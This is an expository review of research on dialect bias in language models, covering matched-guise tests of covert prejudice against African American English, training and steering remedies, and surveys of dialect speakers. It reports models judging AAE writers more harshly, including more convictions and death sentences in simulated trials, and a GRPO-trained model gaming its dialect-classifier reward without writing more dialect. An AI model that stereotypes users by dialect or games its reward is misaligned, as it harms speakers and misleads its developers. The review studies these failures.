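A model can interpret a sentence correctly and still describe its writer less favourably because of the dialect. Linguists have long studied this bias in people with the matched-guise test, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents or dialects and describe the speaker. Because the message stays the same, differences in the descriptions reveal listeners' attitudes to each accent or dialect.

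Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models:

1. They took 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am so happy".
2. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be".
3. They recorded the probability that the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent" as the next word.
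4. They compared the two probabilities for each pair and averaged the results.

An adjective's score is the average of log(probability after AAE ÷ probability after SAE) across tweet pairs. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE tweet and 1% after the SAE one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The prompt contains no mention of race, so the test measures covert prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues also ran the test on unpaired tweets and got similar results.

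The tests covered 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now old. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in people since 1933. When the prompt named African Americans, most of the models produced more positive adjectives than any of the recorded human stereotypes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 linked only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant", to African Americans named in the prompt, but only unfavourable ones to AAE.

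The models also made decisions in imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE tweets and 22.8% with SAE tweets. These differences show that dialect alone could change a model's decision, but the figures don't estimate real sentences because no court works like this.

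Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE separately, and each one triggered negative stereotypes. Alignment could make a model ignore some of them, such as missing "is", without losing literal meaning. But habitual "be" was also among the eight, and merging it with "is" could remove the prejudice only by losing the habitual meaning.

Larger models also predicted AAE text better but showed more covert prejudice against its writers. Better accuracy on AAE therefore does not guarantee fairer judgements, and a method such as TADA, which its developers tested only on accuracy, might leave the prejudice in place.

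Covert prejudice extends beyond AAE. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) used a matched-guise test on housing decisions that also included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They found bias linked to both racial identity and the prestige of the variety. Adversarial training on AAE and SAE alone wouldn't address this bias.

### Preference training and covert bias

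Developers train chatbots on human preferences partly to stop them from producing racist text. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, open stereotypes about African Americans scored 0.22 in GPT-3 and 1.05 in GPT-3.5. Covert stereotypes scored −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

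Finished products can differ in other ways, so Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained models themselves. They applied three methods of preference training to Llama 3 8B and one of them to Mistral 7B, and ran the matched-guise test before and after. None of the methods changed the pattern of covert associations much. Training for longer or on other preference data didn't help, and neither did training on about 75,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAE. Llama 3's associations were even harder to shift when the researchers first trained it to follow instructions.

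The pattern differed from the earlier one. Llama 3 linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. With unpaired tweets, though, nearly every model linked AAE with less prestigious jobs. Covert prejudice therefore varies between models, and a remedy designed around one model's stereotypes may not work for another.

None of this preference data was meant to teach a model to treat writers of AAE and SAE alike. The experiments show that general training to be helpful and harmless doesn't remove covert prejudice, but they didn't test whether training aimed at that prejudice would.

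Two other studies found a similar split using words for social groups instead of dialect. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), further preference training lowered the explicit bias of two small Llama models but barely changed their implicit associations. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that preference training cut explicit racial bias in Llama 3 70B from 49.6% to 8.1% of answers, while implicit bias rose. The trained model seemed to treat an ambiguous "black" as a colour rather than a race. Implicit bias fell when the prompts used racial names.

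That suggests a risk in erasing dialect information, because a model that can't tell that a text is in AAE may also fail to apply whatever it has learned about not stereotyping AAE speakers. The analogy is loose, since a model with no dialect information left would have no basis for stereotyping speakers by dialect. The risk comes from partial erasure, which is what existing methods achieve.

### The same tweets side by side

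Kondapally used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but asked models for ratings instead of measuring the probabilities of adjectives. LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits in six opposed pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness. Each model rated each tweet five times, and Kondapally used the most common score.

Given one tweet at a time, the models rated the SAE versions higher on good traits and the AAE versions higher on bad ones. Most differences were small to moderate. One of the largest was for articulation, where the average difference within a pair was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of those differences. For determination, this ratio was below 0.2.

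When the models then rated both versions of a tweet in one prompt, the gaps between the ratings grew for most traits. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by about half on average, and all except the one for determination were now large. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Trait | LLaMA-3.1-8B, SAE / AAE | GPT-4o mini, SAE / AAE | DeepSeek-V3, SAE / AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
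| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Politeness | 3.75 / 3.15 | 3.26 / 2.64 | 2.83 / 2.26 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |

Of the 36 averages, 35 were less favourable to AAE than to SAE. In one pair, the AAE tweet differed mainly in a missing "is", some punctuation and the spelling "nite nite". It was rated 5 for incoherence and 2 for articulation, while the SAE version was rated 2 and 4. Both versions were rated 3 for intelligence.

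Kondapally argues that side-by-side ratings are closer to real decisions, since employers rank applicants against one another. The format is indeed closer, but two applicants rarely submit the same text in two dialects. A model given such a pair has little except dialect on which to base different ratings. With ordinary applications, other differences might mask the effect of dialect or add to it.

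The exact size of the increase is also open to doubt. Two other versions of LLaMA showed weaker covert effects than LLaMA-3.1-8B when rating tweets side by side. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to rate about 40% of the single tweets but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. The published prompt that labels the dialects always puts the SAE tweet first, so the order may account for some of the gap in the labelled test.

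In side-by-side ratings, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini had larger gaps when the prompt labelled each tweet's dialect. This seems at odds with the favourable open stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found, possibly because they named African Americans, whereas Kondapally named the dialect. A model may have learned to describe a group favourably without learning to rate its members' writing fairly.

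### Training for equal ratings

Kondapally then tried to remove the covert gap from LLaMA-3.1-8B with counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, which aims at invariance of answers. The training works as follows:

1. The original model rates each SAE tweet on its own.
2. Those ratings become the correct answers for both the SAE tweet and its AAE version.
3. An adapter trains until the model reproduces them.

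Kondapally chose the SAE ratings because they were less negative, and says that the aim isn't to treat SAE as the norm.

When the fine-tuned model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In the results section, the gap shrank for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence and grew for intelligence and articulation, yet the introduction lists the last two among the improvements. So only the overall finding, that training helped with some traits and not others, is reliable.

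The results section reports that, in the side-by-side comparison, gaps were smaller for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and larger for the other eight, though most of these changes were small. Telling the model in the prompt not to let dialect influence its ratings helped in some cases, but the effect varied with the prompt's wording and from run to run.

The model was trained to give equal ratings only when it rated tweets one at a time, and this didn't reliably carry over to comparisons. Suppose a model's underlying score is 3.4 for an SAE tweet and 3.1 for its AAE version. When it rates them separately, it gives both a 3 and looks fair. When it compares them, it may give them a 4 and a 3. In a ranking, the difference can matter even if it stays small. If two applicants are otherwise tied and the model always slightly favours SAE, it will always rank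 the SAE writer higher.

Aligning representations could in principle avoid this problem. If a model represented two tweets identically, it could base a preference only on their order, whatever the format of the question. But existing methods leave traces of dialect that probes can find, and a side-by-side prompt lets the model compare those traces directly. Kondapally didn't examine the representations before and after training, and acknowledges that matching scores may produce only "superficial alignment".

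Developers who train for invariance should therefore test it in formats that the training didn't include, with the order of the texts swapped. They should also check the pairs, because crowdworkers wrote the SAE versions of these tweets and may have translated habitual "be" as "is".

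## Tests of generated text: which variety models write in

Language models tend to continue AAE text in SAE, even when they understand AAE well, so understanding and writing need separate tests. In the most detailed study so far, strengthening the dialect signal inside models led them to continue AAE in AAE more often. It also made their sentiment labels more consistent across the two dialects, so consistency doesn't necessarily require erasing dialect. But the study didn't compare this method with adversarial training.

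### Understanding a dialect and writing in it

De Timmerman and colleagues, who tested how well models spot AAE grammar in CORAAL conversations, also had them write each conversation's next turn. All of the models used less AAE than the people in the interviews did. Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning was the best at spotting AAE. Its F1 averaged 0.91 across features with the better of two prompts, compared with 0.69 without reasoning and 0.65 for GPT-4.1 mini. But it also wrote the least AAE and produced the least varied turns.

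Arabic shows the same gap. Its speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn Modern Standard Arabic later, mostly through education. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries and found that the models understood the dialects better than they produced them. Most failed replies were in Modern Standard Arabic. When models did write in dialect, they were no less fluent, so Robinson and colleagues attribute the gap to reluctance rather than inability. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic. Training a model to be a chatbot may make it less likely to use dialect, since two models matched the user's dialect better before that training than after. A few dialect examples in the prompt helped.

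Inability to write AAE also seems to play a part. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three older models to write AAE tweets and compared them with those in TwitterAAE. People used habitual "be" in about 44 of every 10,000 sentences, Gemma 2 in 36 and Llama 3 in only 4. The models also played African Americans being interviewed, with a prompt that didn't mention AAE. In these interviews, Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the people in CORAAL, but habitual "be" only a sixth as often. The life stories the models invented often featured single-parent homes, poverty and violence.

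The counts are rough. Dunlap and McCoy's software detected habitual "be" with 99% accuracy on a small sample, but the form is so rare in CORAAL that a program could reach 99.7% accuracy by never reporting it.

Earlier chatbots also rarely wrote AAE. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted distinctive features of each variety in the messages and replies. The replies kept 78% of the SAE features but only 3% of the AAE ones. GPT-3.5 wrote mostly standard English to everyone, so the 78% doesn't show that it adapted to SAE writers.

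When GPT-3.5 was asked to imitate the writer's style, native speakers of the ten varieties rated its replies 9% more stereotyping and 6% worse at understanding the message than its replies without that instruction. They rated GPT-4's imitations better at understanding than GPT-3.5's, but 18% more stereotyping. So writing more dialect doesn't in itself improve replies, and these ratings don't measure whether speakers want replies in dialect.

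### How Wu and colleagues measured the preference for SAE

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) built 17,479 triplets from TwitterAAE. Each contains an AAE tweet, an SAE translation by the language model Gemini 3 Flash, and a translation of that back into AAE. Three AAE speakers on the research team checked 2,000 of the triplets.

Wu and colleagues tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion weights. In one test, the models labelled the sentiment of each version of a tweet. Dialect group invariance (DGI) is the share of tweets for which the AAE and SAE versions get the same label. Some disagreements could come from a poor translation, so they also calculated a conditional version, cDGI, which counts only tweets that most annotators considered natural AAE and for which the model gives the original and the back-translation the same label.

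Suppose 100 tweets count as natural AAE, and a model gives both AAE versions the same label for 80 of them. If the SAE version also gets that label for 66 of those 80, cDGI is 66/80, or 0.825.

In a second test, the researchers split each tweet in two and had the model choose between an AAE and an SAE version of the second half. The last column shows how often it chose the AAE version when the first half was in AAE.

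| Model | DGI | cDGI | AAE chosen after AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.849 | 0.866 | 63.4% |
| Phi-4 | 0.814 | 0.827 | 40.1% |
| Mistral | 0.795 | 0.815 | 43.4% |
| Phi-3 | 0.780 | 0.792 | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.468 | 0.525 | 44.6% |

cDGI is only slightly higher than DGI, so unstable translations explain little of the disagreement. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of the tweets that passed the filter got a different label in SAE.

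However, cDGI doesn't separate the effect of dialect from general instability. A model that chose among three labels at random would have a cDGI of about 0.33, even though dialect had no effect on it. This matters for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, which often gave different labels to two AAE versions of the same tweet. The translations may also have made the tweets sound more cheerful. A separate sentiment classifier labelled 19% of the original tweets positive, compared with 25% of their SAE translations, although it may have misread the AAE.

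#### Perplexity and the features behind it

Wu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is easier for the model to predict. All six models gave the SAE continuation lower perplexity than the AAE one, even when the first half was in AAE. In a later test, Phi-4's perplexity was 26.7 for SAE continuations of SAE text and 123.9 for AAE continuations of AAE text.

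Spelling probably explains part of this difference, because irregular spelling is hard to predict in any dialect. For example, one of the AAE continuations is "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", and its SAE translation corrects the spelling and capitals.

The strength of the preference for SAE also seems to depend on the grammatical feature. Wu and colleagues sorted AAE features into four classes and found a preference for SAE in every class and every model. It was strongest for sentence-level constructions, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". SAE can express the same literal meaning as negative concord, so rewriting a sentence this way mainly changes its tone. The preference was weaker for the class that includes habitual "be", where rewriting could change the literal meaning.

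The multiple-choice results are less reliable. When Wu and colleagues split the tweets at different points, the rate at which Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening rose from 40.1% to 60.1%. They explain that the two versions then didn't line up, so the continuation in the other dialect could repeat or omit words at the join, and a model might avoid it for that reason alone. Their main measure, which compares the log-probabilities of the continuations, hardly changed with the split and showed a preference for SAE in all six models.

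### How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a model's internal vectors while it is running, without retraining it. Wu and colleagues used it to strengthen the AAE signal:

1. The model reads the AAE and SAE versions of the same text, and the researchers record its vector at the last token of each.
2. They subtract the SAE vector from the AAE vector and average the differences over 7,000 pairs. This gives each layer a direction that points from SAE towards AAE.
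3. They use causal tracing to find the layers that matter most. This means adding random noise to the AAE features in a sentence, then restoring the undamaged vectors one layer at a time to see which layer best brings back the model's original behaviour.
4. They select the four layers with the largest effect.
5. When the model runs, they add the direction to its vectors at those layers.

At each selected layer, the change is:

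new vector = old vector + β × w × d

Here d is the layer's direction, scaled to length one, and w gives more weight to layers that mattered more in causal tracing. The researchers chose β, the overall strength, for each model using 1,000 other pairs.

Steering therefore pushes vectors in the opposite direction from TADA. The choice of layers helped, but less than the direction itself. For Phi-4, adding the direction at four random layers reduced SAE preference about two thirds as much as adding it at the chosen layers.

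### What steering changed

The table compares each model before and after steering on 2,000 new pairs. Perplexity on SAE text should change as little as possible.

| Model | Same sentiment label (DGI) | AAE chosen after AAE | Change in SAE perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 → 0.86 | 39.3% → 58.3% | +4.5% |
| Phi-3 | 0.73 → 0.77 | 32.6% → 56.9% | +19.4% |
| Mistral | 0.79 → 0.86 | 29.5% → 50.1% | +2.6% |
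| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.55 → 0.63 | 43.8% → 66.2% | +0.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 42.9% → 61.0% | +0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.51 → 0.65 | 41.3% → 65.4% | +1.3% |

Every model became more consistent and more likely to continue AAE in AAE, but the models still chose SAE after AAE text in a third to a half of cases. Gemma-3 started at 42.9% in this test and 63.4% in the earlier one, which used different tweets, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the sample.

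Steering also raised the choice of AAE more than LoRA fine-tuning on continuations in the matching dialect did, by 18 to 24 points compared with 6 to 12. Wu and colleagues report that steering reduced bias 5 to 20 times as much as prompting. On their log-probability measure, that range roughly holds for a prompt that only tells the model to treat the dialects as equivalent, but steering was only 1.2 to 5.3 times as effective as a prompt with four worked examples. The examples also raised Mistral's DGI to 0.84, close to the 0.86 from steering. A developer who can't access a model's internal vectors could therefore get part of the benefit by adding examples to the prompt.

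#### Side effects

At the chosen strengths, the models still continued SAE text in SAE almost as often as before. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, changed by at most 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. The clearest drawback was Phi-3's higher perplexity on SAE.

Stronger steering did more damage. At the highest strength tested, Phi-4's perplexity on SAE rose from 26.5 to 45.2, and the rate at which it continued SAE text in SAE fell from 89.1% to 68.1% as it started to continue some of that text in AAE.

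#### What AAE speakers thought

The same three AAE speakers then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts, without knowing which was which. The figures are averages over the three raters.

| Question | Steered | Unsteered | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better matches the writer's dialect? | 73.0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| Which follows more naturally? | 63.3% | 10.6% | 26.1% |
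| Does it sound exaggerated or stereotyped? | 5.1% | 35.2% | – |

The last row is surprising, because one might expect steering towards AAE to produce more caricature. Perhaps the unsteered models, like those Dunlap and McCoy tested, used AAE features clumsily when they used them at all.

These ratings are encouraging, but the raters belonged to the research team. They knew the project's goal and could often have guessed which continuation was steered, since it was likely to contain more AAE. None of them came from the South. Wu and colleagues also left out posts with slurs or explicit sexual terms. Only 18 of the 200 texts had habitual "be" as their main feature, so the ratings provide little evidence about whether steered models use "be" with the right meaning.

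### Consistent answers without erasing dialect

Wu and colleagues strengthened the dialect signal that adversarial training is meant to remove, and answers still became more consistent. This is direct evidence that models can give consistent answers without erasing the dialect signal.

Adding the same steering direction to both dialects leaves them as easy to tell apart at the first steered layer as they were before. If an AAE tweet has the vector a at that layer and its SAE translation has the vector s, steering changes them to a + βwd and s + βwd, and the difference between them is still a − s. Later layers could still reduce the difference, and Wu and colleagues don't report a probe that would show whether they do.

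The choice of continuations gives a second reason to think that dialect information survived. If a model represented the AAE and SAE first halves identically, it would choose the AAE continuation with the same probability p after both. It would then match an AAE first half p of the time and an SAE first half 1 − p of the time, so the two rates would add up to 100%. For Phi-4, they added up to 128% before steering (39.3% and 89.1%) and 147% afterwards (58.3% and 88.7%). After steering, its choice of continuation depended more on the writer's dialect, even though its sentiment labels depended less on it.

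The same calculation shows that under perfect alignment, a model with identical representations for SAE and AAE could write everything in one variety or the other, but it couldn't match each writer's variety unless it got the dialect information some other way. Classification tests can't detect this limitation.

The study doesn't settle the choice between steering and alignment, because it included no adversarial method or other method of erasure. An adversary might have made the labels even more consistent. DGI also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so a model that labelled every tweet "negative" would score a perfect 1. Phi-4's DGI rose slightly to 0.87 at the highest strength, although its handling of SAE got much worse. A better test would check the labels against AAE speakers' own judgements and compare steering with an adversary on the same model.

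### Steering in Arabic

Steering can also make models write more Arabic dialect. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between two Arabic models' representations of dialect and Modern Standard Arabic sentences. They added this difference at one layer while each model wrote the first 30 tokens of a reply. Two speakers of each dialect rated the replies from 1 to 5 for fluency, coherence and authenticity, without knowing which model wrote them. For Egyptian Arabic, the average of the three ratings rose from 3.70 to 4.23 in one model and from 3.51 to 3.86 in the other.

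For Moroccan Arabic, the second model's replies became more authentic but less fluent and coherent, so their average score fell from 3.01 to 2.66. An AI judge scored the same change as an improvement, from 2.94 to 4.06, so a developer relying on it would have missed the decline.

Elozeiri and colleagues also tried amplifying only the individual neurons most closely associated with each dialect. These neurons accounted for 5% to 21% of the dialect direction, and amplifying them didn't make any model switch to dialect after a standard prompt. Dialect information therefore seems to be spread widely through these models. The experiments tested only what the models wrote, so they don't show whether steering also makes answers more consistent in Arabic.

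### DiaLLM: training models to write in a dialect

Painter and colleagues retrained models, which is more expensive. For DiaLLM, released in July 2026, they continued training three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. The later training stages were either broad or targeted. The broad version used general training data and rewarded features from any variety. The targeted version used data and features for one variety at a time (Australian, Indian or Northern British English).

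On each route, the models first learned to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Painter and colleagues then compared three ways of training on preferences:

- *DPO* (direct preference optimisation) uses pairs of better and worse answers.
- *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation) has the model write several answers to a prompt, scores them and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.
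- *GSPO* (group sequence policy optimisation) works similarly but adjusts whole answers rather than individual tokens.

For GRPO and GSPO, 80% of the score came from a classifier that detected dialect features. The rest came from two measures of whether the answer kept its meaning.

#### Benchmarks and output moved separately

Continued training and supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the changes in benchmark scores. Preference training had inconsistent and usually small effects on the scores, but it visibly changed what the models wrote, which benchmarks alone would not have shown.

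Continued training on dialect text wasn't enough to make the models write in dialect. Painter and colleagues counted Indian English features with software that played no part in the training. The features were almost absent after continued training and became common only after fine-tuning on dialect answers. Even then, the software detected at least one dialect feature in only 37.7% of targeted answers in Indian English, 10.0% in Northern British English and 3.3% in Australian English. These are minimum figures because the software checked only for features it could identify reliably.

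Two speakers of each variety then compared answers from the Llama model and chose the one that sounded more dialectal. Each rater judged 25 prompts per comparison. The percentages leave out ties.

| Comparison | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted fine-tuning chosen over the ordinary chatbot | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| Targeted GRPO chosen over broad GRPO | 34% | 71% | 85% |
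| Targeted GRPO chosen over targeted fine-tuning | 46% | 55% | 38% |

Targeting a variety clearly worked for Indian and Northern British English, but not for Australian English, whose grammar is harder to distinguish from the standard. GRPO did not consistently improve on fine-tuning.

#### Why the highest reward didn't sound most dialectal

GRPO optimized most strongly for dialect features and received the highest classifier scores on the targeted route. But when raters had to choose the most dialectal answer from the three preference methods, they chose GRPO's least often. DPO received 50% of the votes for Indian English and 52% for Northern British English, while GSPO received the most for Australian English, with 36%.

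This is probably because the reward measured the wrong thing. Its list of features came from the database behind Multi-VALUE, which records the features that occur in each variety but not which ones make a sentence sound natural or recognisable. Several varieties also share many of these features. The classifier learned to spot them from text that Multi-VALUE's rules had produced. One GRPO answer in Northern British English advises making decisions that "align with me core values". The "me" is a genuine regional form, but it sounds odd in such formal advice.

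Separate counts support this explanation. In Qwen's answers, the independent software found 2.34 dialect features per 1,000 tokens after targeted fine-tuning but 0.87 after GRPO. For Llama, the rate fell less, from 1.51 to 1.24. The models trained with GRPO had apparently learned to score well on the classifier without writing more of the dialect. Raters who preferred the fine-tuned answers to GRPO's also tended to choose the ones with more contractions, which suggests they valued a natural conversational style.

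The evidence for the ranking of the three methods is weaker than the evidence that targeting helps. For Indian English, the two raters picked the same method on only 12% of prompts, while raters choosing at random would agree on about a third. Some of the published agreement figures also can't be right. In the first comparison for Indian English, about 36 of the 50 votes went to the fine-tuned model, so the raters must have agreed on at least 11 of the 25 prompts, or 44%, but the paper reports 28%.

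None of the three target varieties was AAE, so DiaLLM doesn't show how well this training would teach a model to write it. A developer who rewarded AAE features in the same way could similarly end up with a model that inserts "be" wherever the classifier rewards it, even when the sentence doesn't describe a habit.

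## Surveys and interviews: what dialect speakers want

A model that can write in a dialect is useful only if people want it to, and many speakers don't. In a survey of German dialect speakers, more people wanted technology to understand their dialect than to answer in it. Black Americans in US studies often preferred standard replies, especially for formal tasks, but some also found it hurtful when software corrected their AAE. These reactions reflect three different wishes:

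1. To be understood without changing how one speaks or writes.
2. To have one's own text left uncorrected.
3. To receive replies in one's own dialect.

A person can have any of these wishes without the others. Someone who texts friends in AAE may want autocorrect to leave those messages unchanged but prefer a bank's chatbot to answer in standard English.

### Being understood

In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and closely related regional languages, mostly in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Most such speakers also know Standard German, so they can already use tools built for it by switching to it. The survey described various tools and asked respondents how useful each would be for their dialect.

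| Tool | In favour |
|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | 71% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | 48% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34% |
| Transcription of dialect speech into Standard German | 61% |
| Transcription of dialect speech into written dialect | 58% |
| Spelling or grammar checker for the dialect | 25% |

Some respondents worried that a tool wouldn't reproduce their dialect accurately enough. The researchers found respondents through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, among other routes, and 35% were actively trying to preserve their dialect. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to the views of dialect speakers in general. The gap between support for tools that understand dialect and support for tools that answer in it is more reliable, because the same people answered both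 questions. Leaving out the activists, who were keener on several kinds of dialect output, barely changed the ranking of the tools.

Attitudes also varied with the dialect's status. In Switzerland, where dialect has high prestige, 87% of the 46 respondents wanted voice assistants that understand it. The 58 speakers of Low German, a declining regional language with official recognition, favoured chatbots that reply in it more than other respondents in Germany and Austria did. Blaschke and colleagues cite a survey of 37 creole speakers in which those most fluent in the local prestige language were less interested in creole technology.

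German dialect speakers face prejudice from language models too. Every model tested in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) associated them with negative traits. But the German survey can't replace a survey of AAE speakers, who have to consider racial mockery as well as regional stereotypes.

### Being left uncorrected

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, interviewed 13 Black Americans about whether writing tools suited Black users, whether developers had considered Black perspectives, and what benefits or problems the tools brought. Each participant then spent three minutes in Google Docs writing gossip to a friend in their natural style, and discussed the suggested corrections. Finally, the interviewer asked ChatGPT to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular.

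Participants complained that autocorrect changed slang until their messages made no sense. One expected "fleek" (from "on fleek", meaning perfect) to prompt "Did you mean flake?" Several were upset that software underlined their own names or other names common among Black people. They described feeling excluded and self-conscious, and one concluded that the technology "wasn't built for us". Another feared that children would come to think there was only one right way to speak.

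One participant particularly resented corrections in private messages, where she hadn't asked for any. A correction there can also remove social meaning, such as closeness between friends.

Yet many participants valued the same tools at work. One thought they could help people write emails and job applications that get a "foot through the door". Another used Grammarly to sound more intelligent and said the result sounded like a white person, though she rejected the idea that American and white mean the same thing. These participants wanted access to standard English without software imposing it on everything they wrote.

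Dialect speakers may also object to software that corrects their writing towards their own dialect. In the German survey, 59% of respondents opposed spelling or grammar checkers for their dialect, and 65% opposed a standard spelling for it. Several said they wanted their writing to match their local pronunciation and word choice.

Thirteen interviews can show that a reaction exists and why people have it, but not how common it is. The lead researcher recruited participants through personal social media accounts, group chats and university channels. Of the 172 people who answered the screening survey, 71 qualified and 13 completed the study. Ten of the 13 had at least a bachelor's degree, and none was over 44. All had used such tools before, so the study missed people who avoid them altogether.

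### When people want replies in AAE

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, surveyed 104 Black Americans who were familiar with AAE. The scenarios included AI assistants for work and personal tasks, a customer service chatbot, autocomplete for emails and text messages, and a teaching avatar. For each one, participants chose between five options:

- The system always uses mainstream English.
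- It always uses AAE.
- It detects the user's variety and matches it.
- The user can switch between the two in the settings.
- No preference, as long as the system works well.

Most people chose either mainstream English or the switch. Mainstream English was more popular in formal settings, including email, and people were more open to AAE in casual ones. Automatic matching was more acceptable in text messages than elsewhere.

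Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want the freedom to choose AAE. The answers support this, but some people who chose a switch between AAE and mainstream English might leave it on mainstream English and only think that others should have the option. The design of the switch could matter too. One of the 13 interview participants suggested separate "writer's" and "academic" modes, then withdrew the idea because calling the standard "academic" would exclude people.

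The survey is good evidence that preferences depend on the setting, but weak evidence of how many AAE speakers hold each preference. Even a random sample of 104 people would have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points. This sample came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and 81 participants had attended college.

#### What happened when people tried it

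In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested how 498 AAE speakers reacted to two simulated assistants, one using SAE and the other AAE. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They could accept an assistant's help or rely on their own memory. Neither assistant revealed its answer before participants chose, so they could judge it only by how it spoke.

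They accepted help from the SAE assistant more often, trusted it more, and found it more satisfying and less frustrating. These differences were small (0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations), but participants preferred the SAE assistant more clearly when they had to choose one (0.44). The statistics cover only the roughly 400 people who recognised that one assistant was using AAE.

In their comments, about 16% of participants described the SAE assistant as easy to understand, and 9% said the AAE assistant resonated with them. One wrote that the AAE assistant's answers "felt more like me talking". Another said it sounded like a joke, and a third said it didn't seem to know "proper English". That last comment suggests stigma against AAE explains some of the preference for SAE. A developer should still respect the preference, but it could change if the stigma weakened or people got used to hearing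 AAE from machines.

The task also favoured SAE, because the questions were in SAE and the assistants only offered brief help with facts, without any conversation. The preference for SAE doesn't extend to speakers of every minority variety. In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of queer slang showed no significant preference between an assistant that used it and one that used SAE.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) recruited twelve students who had grown up around AAE and used it often. The students read conversations with chatbots that wrote SAE or light, medium or heavy AAE. They rated the SAE chatbot highest on every quality, including trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Heavy AAE did worst, probably because the models produced it largely by respelling words to imitate pronunciation.

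The results were different when eight students heard the chatbots speak. The best chatbot overall combined an African American voice with SAE wording. A chatbot with the same voice and light AAE wording seemed warmer and more like the listener than one with a standard voice and wording. With so few students from one university, small differences mean little, but the results suggest that people may welcome a familiar voice without wanting AAE spellings on a screen.

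### Objections to imitation

One of the two main reasons people object to imitation is that the model does it badly. When ChatGPT continued the gossip stories, one interview participant gave it an "A for effort". Another compared its slang to old 1970s films, called the attempt "almost disrespectful", and felt that it was making assumptions about her. She still thought that AI should perhaps reply in AAE if it could avoid stereotypes, and two other participants wanted it to use AAE so that it would include more people.

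Sandoval and colleagues tested quality by asking 228 Black American annotators to rate continuations of AAE interviews and tweets. Some continuations were the speakers' own words, and others came from models that had seen a few real examples. The annotators didn't know which were which. They rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Source of the text | Contains AAE features, interviews / tweets | Sounds like mockery, interviews / tweets | Would offend me from a chatbot, interviews / tweets |
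|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 / −0.57 | −0.88 / −0.79 | −0.78 / −0.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 / 0.99 | −0.57 / −0.57 | −0.86 / −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 / 0.57 | −0.46 / 0.14 | −0.53 / −0.07 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 / 0.66 | −0.74 / −0.20 | −0.86 / −0.55 |

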